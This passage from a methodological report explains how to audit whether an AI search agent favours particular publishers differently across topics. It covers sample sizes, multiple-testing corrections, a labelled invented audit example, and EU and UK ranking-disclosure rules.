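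The usual patching score divides by the difference between the two runs. If the name matters on health but not on finance, this difference is close to zero on finance and the score is meaningless there, so it is better to report the raw change on both topics. Components that respond to the name on health may be inactive on finance, or they may respond on both topics while later layers do not use the signal on finance. Either finding suggests where to intervene, but the developer still has to check that changing those components changes the agent's choices.

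### How many comparisons are enough

To detect a gap between two topics, each topic needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

independent comparisons. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. SD is the standard deviation of the comparison scores. If 36% of comparisons have a winner and the two sides win about equally often, the variance is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6.

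| Gap between topics | Calculation | Comparisons per topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 × 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.10² | about 565 |
| 5 points | 2 × 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.05² | about 2,260 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons.

The required number assumes independent comparisons, but rotating one pair through a list of ten gives ten comparisons of the same two documents. If comparisons from the same query have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. Finding a 10-point gap then takes about 2,090 comparisons from 209 queries per topic, rather than the 57 queries a developer would use if they ignored the correlation.

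Even a large number of comparisons can leave most sources unresolved. For GPT-5.4-nano's shopping requests, Song and colleagues used 86,362 comparisons to rate 110 sources, and 88 came out neutral. Dividing the same data among ten topics would leave very little data for most topics.

### Thin data and many tests

A statistical model can make better use of thin data by estimating all sources and topics together:

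log-odds of selection = baseline + source + topic + source × topic

The source term measures the agent's general preference for a publisher. The topic term accounts for the agent selecting more documents on some topics than on others. The last term, the interaction between source and topic, measures how the preference for a publisher varies by topic, which is what the audit is meant to detect. The model should also include terms for position and for each query.

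To pool the data, the model assumes that the interactions follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its spread from all sources and topics. It then shrinks each interaction towards zero by the factor

V / (V + SE²)

where V is the variance of the true interactions and SE is the standard error of the raw estimate. Suppose true interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a small website shows a raw interaction of 20 points. With 30 independent comparisons, its standard error is 0.6 / √30, or 11 points, and the estimate shrinks to about 3.4. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.9 points and the estimate is 17.5. This simplified example works in percentage points, but the principle is the same for log-odds.

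Song and colleagues used a cruder form of pooling, giving all sources with fewer than 15 matched pairs a single shared rating. They also slightly penalized extreme ratings and tested whether the size of the penalty mattered. Raising the penalty changed the labels of 1–6% of sources and removing it changed 15%, but no source moved between "preferred" and "dispreferred". An audit should include a similar check.

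To compute confidence intervals, the developer resamples whole queries, with all their comparisons, and refits the model each time. A publisher that appears in only a few queries will be missing from some samples. In Song and colleagues' data, 10% of the rated sources were missing from at least a tenth of the samples, and splitting the data by topic makes such gaps more common. A minimum number of queries per publisher and topic is therefore a better rule than a minimum number of comparisons.

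A few runs of each query are enough to measure how much the results vary between reruns. After that, new queries add more information than further repeats. Repeats are needed even with fixed settings. Song and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero for nearly all their agents, but they warn that models accessed through an API may still give different outputs.

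An audit of 20 publishers on ten topics involves 200 tests, and about ten will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Song and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The developer then treats every result up to the last one that falls below its limit as significant.

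With five tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20, the first three results pass. Only the first two pass under Holm's method, which Selvam and Ghosh used and which limits the chance of any false finding. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a broad search for suspicious publishers, and Holm for a short list of claims the developer intends to act on.

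### When is a preference justified?

A publisher's name is useful evidence if it predicts something the text doesn't reveal, so the most direct test of a preference is whether the publisher is more accurate on that topic. The developer can sample documents the agent retrieved from each publisher on each topic, and ask people who can't see the publisher to check the claims. A preference for a publisher on health is easier to defend if its health documents are right more often than its rivals', but not if only its politics documents are.

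Such checks need about 430 documents from each publisher on each topic to distinguish one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. They also work best on claims with a settled answer, but a publisher's reputation probably matters most for claims without one.

Specialists can rate documents on unsettled questions, such as a treatment that doctors still dispute. They too should see the text without the source's name, or their ratings may only reflect the reputation that the audit is testing. Rating whole publishers takes less work, but one overall rating per publisher can't justify a preference that changes with the topic.

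Users can also give the agent a reason to favor certain sources. If someone asks for peer-reviewed papers or has a membership at a particular shop, the agent should take that into account. Inferring what users want from their votes is riskier, because Yang found that the quality of the cited news outlets didn't significantly affect which answers people preferred.

Even a well-founded preference can be too strong. Suppose a hospital's pages are right 95% of the time and a patient charity's pages 94%. An agent that always chooses the more accurate source will never cite the charity. Citing each half the time would lower accuracy to 94.5%, and many people would accept that loss to keep a second source visible. The standard should therefore apply to the size of the preference as well as its direction.

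It isn't obvious who should set this standard. Developers have the data, but they may also have deals with publishers or sell products of their own. Publishers have an even more obvious interest in the result. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has mainly ruled out certain reasons for ranking sources. Its *Notice under Section 19(1)*, issued in June 2026 under the country's digital markets law, requires Google to rank by objective criteria. It prohibits Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it.

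People who disagree about which newspaper is best can still agree that buying adverts shouldn't affect its rank. But a list of forbidden reasons does little about associations that nobody chose and the model picked up in training. To test for those, it would be sensible for the developer to publish an accuracy standard for each topic before the audit, and for outside specialists to choose the test questions and check the answers.

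### Repeating the audit

The results can go out of date within weeks. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days of citations into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation between pages of the same website carried over from one period to another.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |

These figures are for pages, and preferences for whole publishers may last longer. Still, a developer should repeat the audit after every change to the model, the system prompt or the search index, and also at regular intervals if the index updates continuously.

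Most repeat audits can use a smaller, fixed set of queries. After an update, the developer runs the old and new models on both the old and new search results. If switching models changes the gap in source preferences between topics on both sets of results, the model caused the change. This comparison requires saved search results and the old model, so it is best to run it before the old model becomes unavailable.

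### An invented audit from start to finish

This example uses an invented newspaper, the *Tarnwick Post*, and made-up figures. A developer sends an agent 1,500 health questions and 1,500 finance questions, three times each. The agent cites the *Post* in 24% of health runs and 4% of finance runs. The search returns the *Post* in 60% of health runs and 20% of finance runs. When it does, the agent cites the *Post* 40% of the time on health and 20% of the time on finance. The topics therefore differ both in how often the search returns the *Post* and in how often the agent cites it once it is returned.

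The developer first checks the queries and finds that the agent often adds the *Post*'s name or restricts the search to its website for health topics, but almost never for finance. When the developer removes these additions, the search returns the *Post* in 45% of health runs. Resending the original queries still returns it in about 60%, so the drop isn't noise.

The developer next examines the ranking. The *Post*'s health articles give the answer in the first line, and the retriever, which makes one embedding per page, gives more weight to early text. When the developer scores pages passage by passage instead, competing pages that give the answer further down move up, and the *Post* appears in 30% of health runs. Neither change affects its finance pages.

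To test the source name, the developer needs lists that contain a *Post* document and an equally good rival. The search returns the *Post* for about 300 of the finance questions, and 210 of these have such a rival, just above the 209 that the calculation requires. The developer also takes 210 health questions and rotates each list through ten positions. This produces 4,200 answers and 2,100 comparisons per topic.

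The *Post* beats equally good rivals by 12 points on health and 2 on finance. The difference between topics (the interaction) is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 17. When names and addresses are hidden, the *Post*'s advantage is 2 points on both topics. A relabelling test confirms that the *Post*'s name causes the difference, because adding it to the same text helps on health and has no effect on finance.

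Finally, the developer replays the ordinary sessions and makes the three changes one after another. On finance, the citation rate stays at 20% × 20% = 4% throughout.

| Changes made so far | Returned, health | Cited when returned, health | Cited overall, health | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 24% | 20 points |
| Publisher removed from queries | 45% | 40% | 18% | 14 points |
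| Pages scored by passage | 30% | 40% | 12% | 8 points |
| Names and addresses hidden | 30% | 30% | 9% | 5 points |

The queries account for 6 points of the gap, the ranking for 6 and the name for 3. The other 5 points remain when all three causes are removed. The *Post* probably publishes more on health, and its health articles may answer the questions better.

This split depends on the order of the changes. If the developer had hidden the names first, the health rate would have fallen to 60% × 30% = 18% and the gap to 14 points, so the name would have accounted for 6 points instead of 3. This is because a name can affect only documents that the agent has retrieved, and the agent would have retrieved twice as many at that point. The developer should report both figures.

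Finally, to test whether accuracy justifies the *Post*'s advantage on health, specialists check 400 of its health documents and 400 from rivals without seeing the source names. They find 93% of the *Post*'s documents and 92% of the rivals' correct, a difference of 1 percentage point with an interval from about −3 to 5. The results therefore give little support for the preference, although the *Post* may be slightly more accurate.

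The developer stops the agent from adding publishers' names to queries unless the user asks for them, and keeps the new scoring method. Together, these changes reduce the gap from 20 points to 8. The developer still lets the agent see publishers' names in the results, because health documents sometimes disagree and the agent may need to know who wrote them. The developer then repeats the matched comparisons on new questions, since the changes will bring up different competing sources.

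### What outsiders can audit

People outside the company can ask the agent many questions, repeat them, and count the citations by topic. They can also compare citation rates for documents at the same visible search rank, as Kakimov and colleagues did for Google's AI Overviews. They usually can't see the candidate set, so they need a substitute for it.

Jiang and colleagues tested two substitutes for ChatGPT's candidate set. For each of 80 questions, they collected up to five pages of Google results and ran OpenAI's API 20 times with web search on. They did this within three days of collecting ChatGPT's answers. They then counted how many of the pages and sites ChatGPT cited in its 20 runs appeared in the substitutes.

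| Share of ChatGPT's citations found | GPT-5.3 Instant, pages | GPT-5.3 Instant, sites | GPT-5.5 Instant, pages | GPT-5.5 Instant, sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 26.1% | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| All pages listed by the API | 22.9% | 38.3% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Both together | 28.3% | 50.3% | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even together, they missed almost three quarters of the cited pages and about half of the cited sites. ChatGPT cited only about 6% of the pages in their combined set.

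Variation between runs probably explains part of the shortfall. ChatGPT's candidate pages change so much from run to run that a second batch of ChatGPT runs would also miss many of the pages found in the first. Comparing two such batches would show how well a perfect substitute could do.

The pages the API cited were a narrower but better guide to ChatGPT's citations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT also cited 23.3% of those pages and 40.5% of their sites. An outsider can therefore use the API to roughly identify the sites ChatGPT tends to cite, but not to explain why it didn't cite a particular page.

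The greater danger for a topic audit is that the missing half of the sites may not be random. For example, the German newspaper *Welt* ranked far higher on ChatGPT's website than through the API. If such differences are larger for news than for health, an audit through the API would either find a difference between topics that website users never see or miss a real one.

### What search services must disclose

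Disclosure rules could fill part of this gap. The main EU rule on ranking, Article 5 of the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires search engines to publish a current, plain description of the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. They don't have to disclose their algorithms.

The regulation was largely dormant for years, but BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes recent action under it by the Italian and French regulators against two online marketplaces, Refurbed and Booking. According to Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, the European Commission's plan to simplify digital law would repeal the regulation. The repeal is not yet law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had only just agreed on their position for the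 final negotiations. Göhsl's (2026) *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* points out that repeal is complicated because the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on this regulation for its definition of a search engine.

ChatGPT also faces new duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and that it has until January 2027 to comply. Fernandez's *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU* (2026) lists the duties, which include a yearly independent audit, an assessment of risks to society and access to data for approved researchers. The Commission can also require OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish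 the explanation.

The designation may also matter for the older regulation. Both laws define a search engine in nearly the same words, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that ChatGPT search falls outside Article 5. If the article applies, OpenAI's statement that "multiple factors" affect ranking would hardly be enough, since it gives neither the main parameters nor their weight.

In Britain, the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) applies only to Google and covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results. Google has until 17 December 2026 to start explaining publicly how it ranks unpaid results and giving advance notice of important changes. It must give 30 business days' notice if publishers could act to reduce the effect, and 15 for other large changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about a change within 30 business days of its introduction,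 Google must report it to the CMA.

A separate rule, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to explain how its generative AI uses publishers' content and to let publishers control that use. Google must also give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in its AI search features.

An outside auditor would gain most from the notice periods and researcher access. With 15 or 30 business days' warning, an auditor can measure citations by topic before and after a change to Google's ranking. Approved researchers might be able to ask OpenAI for the queries and candidate sets behind a sample of answers, if they can tie the request to a risk the Act covers. Published descriptions of ranking will help less, because a list of general factors can't show why one newspaper does better on health than on finance.
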